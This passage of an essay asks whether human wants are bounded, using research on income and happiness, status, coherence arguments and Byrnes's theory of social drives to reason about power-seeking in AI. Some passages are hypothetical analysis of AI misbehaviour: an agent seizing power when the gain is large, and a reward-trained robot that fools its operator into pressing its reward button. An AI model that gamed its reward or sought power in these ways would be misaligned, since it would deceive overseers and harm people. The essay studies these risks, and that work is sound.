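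Average happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain. Happiness levelled off above $100,000 only for the least happy 15–20%. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, the rise became steeper above $100,000. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the least happy group may have troubles that a high income does not relieve, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

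For most of the sample, happiness never stopped rising with income, but the gain was small throughout. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or a little over one point for each of the roughly four doublings in that range. The first doubling takes an extra $15,000 a year, while doubling an income of $250,000 would take an extra $250,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's earlier data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as a weekend and less than a third as much as a headache.

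A want that slows down like this differs from one that stops, and the difference matters when the prize is very large. Suppose three people each have an income of $100,000 and can gamble on a scheme that would pay them $100 billion a year. If the scheme fails, their income falls to $15,000 a year or, in a harsher version, to $1 a year, representing ruin. The table shows the minimum chance of success each person would need to take the gamble.

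| How the person values income | Failure leaves $15,000 | Failure leaves $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing above $100,000 has any value | never gambles | never gambles |
| Each doubling is worth the same | above 12% | above 45% |
| Each dollar is worth the same | above about 1 in 1.2 million | above about 1 in 1 million |

The person in the middle row is far more cautious than the one in the bottom row. But only the person in the top row has satiable wants in the strict sense, and the happiness data mostly resemble the middle row. The comparison is rough because it treats happiness as what people pursue and extends a curve measured over ordinary incomes to billions of dollars. People may also feel slightly better with more money but not be willing to do much to get it.

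Killingsworth's later *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares a US sample of 33,269 people with two wealthy samples, of 49 and 2,129 people, and finds the wealthy substantially happier. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said the continuing rise counts against the worry that people are not chasing what makes them happy. As Xataka On's *To No One’s Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed That Money Does* points out, Killingsworth published the study himself, without peer review. Like the joint paper, it compares different people at different incomes, so the pattern may arise because cheerful people earn more.

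### Lottery winners

Lotteries help with this problem because chance decides who gets the money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players and compared winners of large prizes with similar players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, and the gain showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Extra wealth therefore seems to cause a lasting improvement in how people judge their own lives.

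Lotteries can also test the idea that people want only a fixed sum of money. Someone whose only goal was to collect a certain amount over a lifetime would earn a dollar less for every dollar won. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, found that Swedish winners cut their earnings immediately and that the cut lasted, but it was modest. According to the researchers' model, each extra dollar of unearned income reduces lifetime earnings by 17 cents for someone aged 20 and by 4 cents for someone aged 60. The rest of each dollar would be extra money to spend, save, give away or pay in tax.

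Most winners, then, had not been working towards a fixed sum that the prize helped them reach. This is some evidence that their wants were not satisfied at the level of wealth they had reached. It isn't evidence that their wants were unlimited, because people also work for company, routine and self-respect, and may keep a job they no longer need. The study also cannot show where winners would stop, because a target well beyond the prize might affect their behaviour only when they came close to it.

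### Security and freedom from others

Money is mostly a means to other things. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) estimated how much people value small increases in various aspects of life. They valued increases in concrete things such as family well-being, financial security and health most. Individuals differed considerably, even within the same demographic group.

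The things people value most may be limited in quantity and reach but not in time. Having a healthy family doesn't require vast resources, but people rarely put an end date on wanting one. A mother who wants her children to be safe this year also wants them to be safe in forty years. In the worked example, an agent that wanted to keep its 100 units for a century was willing to seize power at much worse odds than one that wanted to keep them for a year.

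The desire for power may have a similar structure. A person with power can give orders to others and can avoid taking orders from them. Psychologists ran nine studies in Europe, the United States and India to find out which of these people want. The more people experienced power as autonomy, the more they desired it, but experiencing it as influence over others did not predict the desire. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, satisfied the desire for power.

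If this holds generally, most people stop wanting more power once nobody can tell them what to do. A plumber who leaves a bullying employer and sets up on her own may have all the power she wants. But in Hobbes's lawless world, she would need enough power over other people to keep them away, and it is hard to say how much would be enough. The results also describe what people want on average, and a small minority who enjoy giving orders could do a great deal of damage without changing the average much.

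### Why rank cannot satisfy everyone

Social rank works differently, because one person's gain is another's loss. Psychologists use "status" to mean the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person gets from others. Cameron Anderson, John Angus Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the evidence in *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015) and concluded that the desire is fundamental. They found it across cultures, ages, genders and personalities. People keep track of their status, prefer settings that give them more of it, and react strongly when it is threatened.

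If people wanted only a decent amount of respect, everyone could have enough. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, tested whether people also want more respect than others get. They put 226 students in laboratory groups of five and had them rate one another based on invented personality scores. They then gave each student a made-up status rating from the group, either 4 or 6 out of 7, and a made-up average rating for the others, also either 4 or 6.

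Students felt better when their own rating was high, and also when the others' ratings were low. Those with a 6 felt better if the others had a 4 than if everyone had a 6, although this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Students who heard that everyone had a 6 felt no better than students who heard that everyone had a 4.

In a second study, 715 people recruited online chose between imaginary groups. One choice was between having a status of 5 while others averaged 6, and having a status of 4.5 while others averaged 4. Anderson and Hildreth used a measure from economics to interpret such choices. If x is a person's own status and y is everyone else's average, the measure amounts to ranking the groups by x / y^γ. When γ is 0, only the person's own level matters, and when γ is 1, only the ratio to others matters. A person prefers the second group if

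4.5 / 4^γ > 5 / 6^γ,

that is, if γ is more than about 0.26. Overall, participants preferred to stand higher than others even when it meant lower status for everyone, themselves included.

Anderson and Hildreth conclude from the first experiment that people do not care at all about their absolute level of status. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from 226 students' reactions to a score. A 6 out of 7 may also mean very little when everyone has one, like a top grade that a teacher gives the whole class. If so, the students had no clear idea of an absolute level to care about. Still, the results suggest that many people want a good position compared with others.

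Not everyone can have a high rank. A group of ten has one first place and five places in the top half. Anyone who moves up a place moves someone else down, and doubling the group's wealth creates no new first places. One person's desire for rank can be satisfied, because nobody can rise above first place, but the resources needed to stay there depend on the rivals. Suppose two collectors each want to own more stamps than the other. At any moment, either could be satisfied by having one more stamp than the other, but no number of stamps would satisfy both. Two people who share a goal with an obvious upper limit can therefore use unlimited resources pursuing it.

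People partly avoid this problem by competing for different things. The best baker in a village and its best goalkeeper can both be first without having to defeat each other.

The desire for status can also restrain people. Five pre-registered studies in *Be careful what you wish for* found that people give less status to those who seem to want it strongly, mainly because they see such people as selfish. Someone who wants respect therefore has a reason to avoid openly grabbing for power. They also have a reason to hide how much they want, so surveys may underestimate it.

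### What people want for the world

Most of the studies above concern what people want for themselves. Many people also want things for everyone, and these impartial aims often have no limit. The goal of ending all suffering is limited in quantity, since it would be complete when no suffering remained, but it covers all places and times. The goal of creating as many happy lives as possible has no limit in quantity, place or time. A nurse could hold both goals while renting two rooms and giving a tenth of her salary to charity. Her neighbours would be right that her personal wants are modest, but they could overlook her impartial goals.

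Living modestly is therefore poor evidence that someone's goals are bounded. Maximilien Robespierre, for example, lodged in a carpenter's house throughout the Terror of the French Revolution, and he defended the Terror as a way to build a virtuous republic.

In Bain and Bongiorno's lottery study, a person with strong impartial aims should choose the top prize, because $100 billion could help a great many people. Those who chose it were more likely to say they would use the money to help others. But Reynolds reports that a majority of them planned to spend it on themselves, and that they gave their own interests more importance than other participants did. Their stated values showed no more concern for other people's welfare than other participants' did. The many who chose $10 million or less may have lacked strong impartial aims, or may not have thought of them because the question was about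 their own ideal life. The study is therefore much better evidence about personal wants than about impartial ones.

The nurse doesn't try to seize the national treasury and spend it on the poor because she would fail, because she thinks stealing is wrong, and because she cares much less about strangers than about her own family. The last reason would weaken as the number of people she could help grew. Suppose she values a good year for a stranger at one ten-thousandth of a good year for herself. The power to give 100 strangers a good year is then worth a hundredth of a year to her, or less than four days, so she would not give up a week for it. The power to give 8 billion people a good year is worth 800,000 of her own good years.

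Few people add up benefits to strangers so consistently, and many would refuse to harm anyone to increase the total. But by this calculation, someone whose personal wants are easily satisfied could still have a very strong reason to seek power. The same problem arose in the worked example, where a slight preference for more resources was enough to make an otherwise restrained agent attack when the potential gain was large.

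### People with very large fortunes

Some people keep accumulating wealth long after they can buy everything they want for themselves. Warren Buffett bought a house in Omaha in 1958 and stayed there as he became one of the richest people in the world. He ran his company, Berkshire Hathaway, into his nineties and pledged to give away more than 99% of his wealth. He may have enjoyed the work, liked being ahead of other investors or wanted to do more good with the money. We can't tell from his fortune alone which of these mattered most.

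Billionaires are also an unusual group, because most people who wanted to stop earlier did. A founder who wants $10 million can sell her company when it is worth that much, and few people will ever hear of her. The lives of the very rich show that some people accumulate wealth with no obvious stopping point, but not how common such people are.

Lottery winners are less unusual in this respect, since they did not have to pursue wealth for decades to get it. Their behaviour shows what people do with real money, but most prizes are far too small to free anyone from ordinary limits. Researchers can survey people about any sum, but the answers show only what people expect to want. Someone who has never had $10 million may be wrong about whether, with that much, they would still want $20 million.

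Even a person with $100 billion has far from unlimited means. That money would cover about five days of US federal spending, and its owner still has to find willing sellers and can still go to prison. Experiments can give people a kind of power over others that money doesn't, but only on a tiny scale.

The point at which someone stops wanting more money also depends on what money can buy. An extra billion dollars does little for a billionaire's health today, because no medicine for sale will give him another century of life. If a company offered such a medicine for $50 billion, a man who had been content with $1 billion would want much more, although his values had not changed. Bostrom's warning about advanced technology applies here too, since technology that creates new uses for resources can raise how much is enough for a person or a machine.

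## Whether humans are too inconsistent to seek power

A man can want to be enormously rich and still spend his evenings watching football. If most people are like him, their wants could be unlimited and the world would still look fairly calm, because they pursue those wants too weakly and inconsistently to have much effect. Limited coherence could therefore explain human restraint without anyone's goals being bounded.

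### Pseudo-agents

Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards a goal without being utility maximisers. A pseudo-agent makes some outcome more likely in a range of circumstances, but doesn't take every good opportunity to bring it about. In her view, people are pseudo-agents at best, and so is every other physical system with goals, because true maximising would take an impossible amount of computation.

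Some pseudo-agents are closer to maximisers than others. A thermostat switches the heating on and off, and a more capable one might also open and close the windows. A far more capable one might renovate the house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68°F. A person in a cold room shuts the window, perhaps buys a heater, and then moves on to other things. Grace suspects that humans are not very far along this spectrum, but far enough to be alarming.

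Grace also doubts that a single spectrum is enough, since judging options consistently is different from tending to make oneself more consistent. If people are inconsistent but keep trying to become less so, their restraint may be temporary. She contrasts this with an imagined household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for new ways to tidy or tend to become more consistent.

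### The money pump

According to the coherence argument, capable agents will not stay inconsistent, because inconsistency leads to losses. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with an academic who prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. She holds contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to get A back. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer her C again.

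Such preferences can come from a sensible-looking rule. Suppose A pays $100,000, B pays $104,000 and C pays $108,000, while A is the most prestigious and C the least. The academic chooses by prestige when the difference in pay is under $5,000, and by pay when it is larger. She therefore prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. Fifty trips round the cycle would cost her $3,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied this kind of reasoning to advanced AI in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He argued that an agent whose decisions fit no consistent utility function is wasting something it values, so a sufficiently capable agent should notice and stop.

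A real academic would probably refuse to pay by the second round. But she only has to change one decision to protect her money, and the rest of her preferences can stay inconsistent. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions, which may be false. Some of them assume that an agent ignores the options it has already turned down. Suppose a woman cannot rank being a doctor against being a violinist, even if one of the jobs pays $1,000 more. She might swap a doctor's job for a violinist's, then swap that for the same doctor's job at $1,000 less. She can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything worse, without deciding which career she prefers.

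### Consistency without ambition

Even a perfectly consistent agent need not be ambitious. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching perfectly maximises a function that equals 1 if the creature does exactly what it does at each moment, and 0 otherwise. Twitching is not what anyone means by pursuing a goal, so an agent can maximise a utility function without pursuing goals in the worrying sense.

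The same latitude applies to ordinary people. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the trip. A person could also consistently rank a quiet life above everything else. Like the power-seeking theorems, the coherence argument needs a further assumption about what the agent wants.

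Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that the implication fails logically, but thinks that coherence still changes which behaviour is likely. She focuses on whether an agent's behaviour fits the preferences it actually has. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the stop, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect the second couple to drive off once they settle the argument.

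Grace describes three ways in which pressure towards coherence could act. An agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. She guesses that reform usually leaves an agent wanting much the same things but wasting less effort, like a company that stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. But makers and employers don't always want more coherence. Grace remarks elsewhere that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

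An agent's attempt to make its preferences coherent can also fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. Grace judges that it is now exactly as incoherent as before. Before the change, a trader charging a cent per swap could lead it from apples to pears to oranges and back to apples, taking three cents. After the change, the trader can still take three cents by using bananas instead of oranges. Grace thinks such failures are probably rarer than successful attempts, but she isn't sure.

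In humans the pressure has been weak enough to leave plenty of inconsistency after hundreds of thousands of years. Grace's example is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. In its usual form, people face two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

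Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. This inconsistency makes people cautious when they have something certain to lose, which would discourage a risky grab for power. But some apparent inconsistency may be useful to the person who shows it. Grace mentions that hypocrisy can benefit social animals, and a hypocrite may have clear goals.

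### Are more intelligent agents more coherent?

If intelligence reliably brought coherence, the cleverest people should be the most single-minded. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected the opposite and tested the idea by surveying 14 acquaintances. All had or were working towards PhDs and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them listed 60 entities, including animals and other organisms, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Those six judged how well each entity's behaviour could be explained as trying to optimise a single fixed utility function, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

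Within each category, the entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. At the same level of intelligence, AI models ranked far below living creatures on coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, and no rater ranked both qualities, so the raters weren't simply reporting a theory about how the two are related.

The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the experiment a pilot and suggests that people may find clever creatures' plans harder to follow and mistake them for incoherence. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but behave in more complex ways. We can also learn little from the list about the full range of human intelligence, because the person who chose the humans on it was uncomfortable naming anyone thought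 unusually stupid.

Low coherence would not necessarily make an agent harmless either. A reader of Sohl-Dickstein's post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that its argument seems to assume that only a more coherent agent can harm a less coherent one. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for a similar possibility, describing an agent's effective capability as roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 100 units of capability that applies 30% of them coherently has 30 effective units, while a more coherent agent that applies 80% of its 10 units has only 8. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, therefore prefers to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. By that standard, humans are formidable even if they are incoherent.

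Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements of language models, which they could ask the same question again and again. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

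Error-incoherence can rise while a system improves. Suppose an archer's arrows land on average 3 cm left of the target, with a variance of 3. Her squared bias is 9, so her error is 12 and her error-incoherence is 25%. After practice, her average is 1 cm off and her variance is 2. Both parts of the error have fallen, but her error-incoherence has risen to 67%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median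 length of reasoning, the answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but variance made up a noticeably larger share of their error.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they improved faster at learning the right objective than at following it consistently.

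*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes what this implies. In another family of models, Gemma 3, larger models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions and only slightly more incoherent on the hardest group. The critique adds that a system with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would count as highly incoherent despite making hardly any errors, and that a rock would count as perfectly coherent. A member of the "Hot Mess" research team conceded in reply that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence.

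That concession seems right, and the measure is even less relevant to the question about humans. It tests whether repeated attempts at a task with a known right answer fail in the same way, not whether an agent has a hidden goal or whether a person's choices over a lifetime serve a consistent goal. But one of the study's explanations does apply to long human projects. Hägele and colleagues note that random deviations usually accumulate over a sequence of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers corrected them in one test with o4-mini, where variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but people and machines often cannot undo their actions in the world and try again.

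### Would more consistent people be more ruthless?

Suppose gaining control of a country takes five years of steady plotting, and each month the plotter may lose interest for good. If he has a 95% chance of keeping at it each month, he has only about a 5% chance of lasting all 60 months. At 99% a month the figure is 55%, and at 99.9% it is 94%. If inconsistency is what restrains him, a fairly small improvement in his habits, or a staff that keeps him to the plan, could remove most of the restraint. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that people may already use their intelligence to become more coherent when they form organisations with a mission, and that AI systems able to examine their own behaviour might do something similar. He would treat intelligence and coherence rising together as a warning sign. If an inconsistent agent didn't seek power, that would be little evidence that a more consistent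 successor wouldn't.

However, the same arithmetic makes it doubtful that inconsistency is the main restraint on people. Someone with an even chance of completing ten years of medical training must have about a 99.4% chance of carrying on each month. If she were equally persistent about a five-year plot to seize power, she would have a 71% chance of seeing it through. Yet hardly any of the world's millions of doctors attempt a coup.

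Some people who expect ruthless AI explain human restraint by saying that humans aren't smart or reflective enough. On this view, humans who thought more would see how useful power is for most of their aims and would seek it. Byrnes rejects this explanation. He gives no detailed rebuttal in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, but his account of reflection and planning suggests one.

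An agent that simply wants some outcome will endorse that desire when it reflects, because the desire's main effect is to help bring the outcome about. It will also protect the desire from change and look for better ways to satisfy it. More reflection would make such an agent more effective and, if power helps, more dangerous. Byrnes thinks human reflection mostly works differently because of what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothesised brain signal that makes real or imagined approval rewarding in itself. People mostly endorse the desires that their friends and idols would admire. A man who wants sweets but wishes he didn't will use reflection to resist his appetite, and he may be happy for his values to change over the years.

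Byrnes explains long-term planning in the same way. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years has never felt the rewards of being one. He thinks such a student almost always keeps going because she feels proud now, when she tells people about the plan or imagines telling them. People can therefore be very persistent about plans that others admire, but may never start plans that attract no approval. That would explain why someone who can plan her way through medical school might never consider plotting a coup.

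This account depends on a brain mechanism that Byrnes has not fully worked out, and it doesn't make reflection safe for everyone. Someone who idolises conquerors may decide on reflection to pursue conquest, and people's values may move further apart as they try to make them systematic. But the account undermines the assumption that becoming more consistent always makes people more ambitious. The man who wants to be rich and watches football has at least two conflicting desires, and if he thought about it for long enough, he might give up on getting rich.

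## Social motives and shared human values

People are mostly safe around one another, and a common explanation is that they care about one another and about the norms they share. If so, it may not matter much for safety whether their goals are bounded. A missionary may want to convert every person on Earth and still refuse to convert anyone by force, because she cares about them and thinks force is wrong. If motives like hers explain most human restraint, we can infer little from humans about how safe an agent with modest goals but none of these motives would be.

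### Do people care about others for their own sake?

*Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) defends the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that sympathy for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. Batson describes the opposing view as the orthodox one in Western thought. The French moralist La Rochefoucauld, for example, thought that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain from which we expect to gain.

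Researchers can compare the two answers by making it easy for people to look away. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues had 44 students watch a young woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, then asked whether they would take her place. Some students could leave after the first two of ten rounds, while others would have to watch all ten. Some had read that Elaine shared their values and interests, and others that she did not.

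Among students who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64% volunteered if they had to keep watching, but only 18% if they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, the figures were 82% and 91%. The second group apparently wanted her pain to stop, not just to avoid seeing it. With only 11 students in each condition, the percentages are rough, and La Rochefoucauld could reply that the volunteers expected to feel guilty if they left. The experiment also shows how much sympathy can depend on seeing the other person as similar to oneself.

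### Byrnes's account of sympathy

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a detailed account of where social motives come from, starting from a puzzle. Inherited circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, make pain feel bad and food feel good to someone hungry, while the cortex learns about the world from scratch. The inherited circuits can't contain information about particular people, yet a woman feels a jolt of pleasure when a friend tells her that a colleague finds her attractive. Some inherited mechanism must be reacting to a thought that evolution could not have anticipated.

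Byrnes suggests that it works as follows:

1. Inherited detectors respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking.
2. The brain learns to predict when these detectors will respond, so merely thinking about a person has a similar effect. In the same way, someone who fears spiders becomes uneasy on hearing that there is one behind her.
3. When another person comes to mind, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body's sensations. The inherited circuits can then treat any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment as the other person's.
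4. The circuits turn that feeling into a reward or a punishment, depending on whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy. The effect is stronger when the encounter seems important.

A rough formula for the last step is

reward = s × a × f,

where f is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, a is the observer's momentary arousal, and s is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. Suppose someone seems to feel −5 and the observer's arousal is 2. The observer gets −10 if the sufferer is a friend, and +10 if the sufferer is an enemy. A boss's displeasure hurts more than a neighbour's because a is larger.

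Byrnes calls the result Sympathy Reward when the other person is a friend, and Approval Reward when that friend is also thinking about you. He thinks the same circuit produces both. When a friend makes eye contact with you, she is almost certainly thinking about you, so any pleasure in her face probably has something to do with you. After many such moments, you want her to like you as well as to be happy.

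### From approval to pride

The wish for approval would do little to restrain people if it stopped working whenever they were alone. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes again uses the example of a spider to explain why it might keep working. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, you could solve the problem by closing your eyes. The brain avoids this by generalising from seeing a spider to believing that one is nearby, so the belief itself feels bad.

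Approval can work the same way. You may feel a rush of pleasure when you realise that a puzzling remark someone made an hour ago was a compliment. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes proposes that people learn to get a faint version of this pleasure whenever they like, by imagining how they look to their friends and idols. He guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and thinks the result is what we call pride.

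A robot trained with an ordinary reward would learn something different. Suppose an operator secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that the robot would learn to want the operator to notice it following the rules. It gets no reward for following them when it is alone, so further learning would remove any tendency to do so. Fooling the operator into pressing the button would be just as good for the robot.

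In a person, by contrast, the reward depends partly on what she is thinking. If she considers keeping a lost wallet, she imagines how her friends would see her, and this feels bad immediately, even if none of them will ever know. Being honest feels better to her even when no one is watching, so learning does not remove her honesty.

Suppose someone finds a wallet containing $50, and getting caught keeping it would be as bad as losing $1,000. An agent that cares only about the money and the penalty keeps the wallet if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. A person who would also feel shame as bad as losing $200 returns it even if she has no chance of getting caught. If the wallet contained $10,000, she would keep it, unless her shame grew with the size of the theft, as it probably would.

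Sympathy alone would not give her this kind of restraint. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward by itself would make an agent want as much pleasure and as little displeasure in the world as possible. Such an agent might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He thinks Approval Reward is what makes people respect other people's wishes and take pride in following norms. If he is right, sympathy can create an unbounded goal, and people are safe mainly because they refuse to use certain means.

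### Neuroscience and hypothesis

Only part of this account is established neuroscience.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Inherited circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem influence hunger, fear and social behaviour. | Established |
| Animals have inherited reactions to members of their own species. | Established |
| Rats sometimes help other rats, for example by freeing them from a restraint. | Experimental finding with several possible explanations |
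| The brain reads other people's feelings by briefly ignoring its own body. | Byrnes's hypothesis |
| Particular groups of cells register whether someone is a friend or an enemy. | Byrnes's hypothesis; as far as he knows, nobody has found them |
| One circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval. | Byrnes's hypothesis, which he calls speculative and at best oversimplified |

Byrnes admits that the rats don't need his circuit. A rat might simply find it rewarding to hear another rat's happy squeak.

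In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a rival explanation, in which empathy arises naturally in a brain that learns to predict its own rewards and did not have to evolve for its social benefits. Such a brain would expect another creature's pain to feel bad because the situation resembles being in pain itself. Byrnes objects in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. A person who hits their own thumb with a hammer feels pain, but a person who sees a neighbour do it does not, and a good learner should notice the difference. On Byrnes's view empathy needs special machinery, while on Millidge's it may be common among learning systems.

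The evidence that people internalise norms does not depend on either explanation. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a "norm system," proposed by many psychologists and philosophers, through which people pick up the rules around them, follow them and punish those who break them. Much of this seems to be fast and automatic.

Byrnes's theory has more trouble with punishment. A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that people can win approval by punishing a liar only if others already see such punishment as a sign of valuing honesty. Approval Reward could therefore sustain a custom of punishment, but something else must have started it. Byrnes replied that it could start with ordinary conflicts. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth argues for sushi, and Alice gets angry. Everyone learns from such conflicts that people get angry at what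 they dislike. Carol can then show her friend Doris that she values honesty by getting angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible, but still wanted to know how the brain updates its classification of someone as a friend or an enemy.

### When social motives fail

Wanting approval restrains people only to the extent that the people they admire value restraint, and people are selective about whom they admire. Byrnes observes, for example, that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

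Sympathy also fails in several ways. A person may not notice that someone is suffering, may not see them as a person, or may regard them as unimportant or as an enemy. Sympathy itself makes some of these failures more likely, because another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about. Helping can end the unpleasantness, but it is often easier to look away or decide that the victim deserved it.

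A reader of *Social drives 1* doubted that people sort others into friends and enemies so neatly, since people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes has suggested elsewhere that the same person can seem like a friend or an enemy depending on what one is paying attention to, and that this can change quickly. That would explain the compassion for the soldier, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any mixture of kindness and cruelty would fit it.

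It is also unclear how long pride lasts without any chance of getting caught. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. He notes that a pessimist could say this works only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible, and that a sufficiently powerful agent would no longer find it plausible. An optimist could answer that people care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, who obviously can't catch them.

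Byrnes expects the feeling to outlast the belief at least for a while, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside would stay anxious despite knowing that it can't get out. But people who break a norm in secret and feel no effect may gradually learn that it is safe. Most people are never completely and permanently certain that they won't be caught, so we can't tell from them whether the feeling would last. Rulers sometimes come close to that certainty, but they are unusual in other ways.

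### Psychopathy as a partial test

If social motives are the main restraint on people, those who largely lack them should be much less restrained. Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits that includes callousness, shallow emotions, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsiveness. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined studies of 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults have it. The estimate fell to 1.2% when only studies that used the standard clinical checklist were included. Even at the lower rate, more than 60 million adults worldwide would have it.

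Psychopaths' sympathy seems to be weak, though not absent. Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced Spontaneous but Relatively Normal Deliberate Vicarious Representations in Psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of hands touching affectionately or painfully. At first, the offenders showed less activity than the other men in brain areas that are also active when people are touched in these ways themselves. The difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt. The offenders could apparently empathise, but did so less readily.

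Byrnes suspects that the cause, at least in one common type, is low physiological arousal. In the formula above, a would be close to zero, so other people's feelings would have little effect on the person, while hunger and other drives kept their normal strength. Such a person would care little about admiration but could still want to dominate, because Byrnes attributes the wish for prestige mainly to Approval Reward and treats the wish to be feared as a separate drive. He offers all this as a hypothesis, and it does not cover everyone diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. He thinks some of them have something more like an anger disorder.

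Psychopathy is associated with more crime and violence. *A Large-Scale Meta-Analysis Relating the Hare Measures of Psychopathy to Antisocial Conduct* (Leistico et al., 2008) combined 95 studies of 15,826 people and found an overall effect size of 0.55, conventionally a medium effect. The effect was 0.60 for impulsiveness and an antisocial lifestyle, but only 0.38 for callousness and manipulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the first set of traits includes past offences, which help to predict new ones. Still, weak sympathy seems to be only part of the reason psychopathic people commit more crimes.

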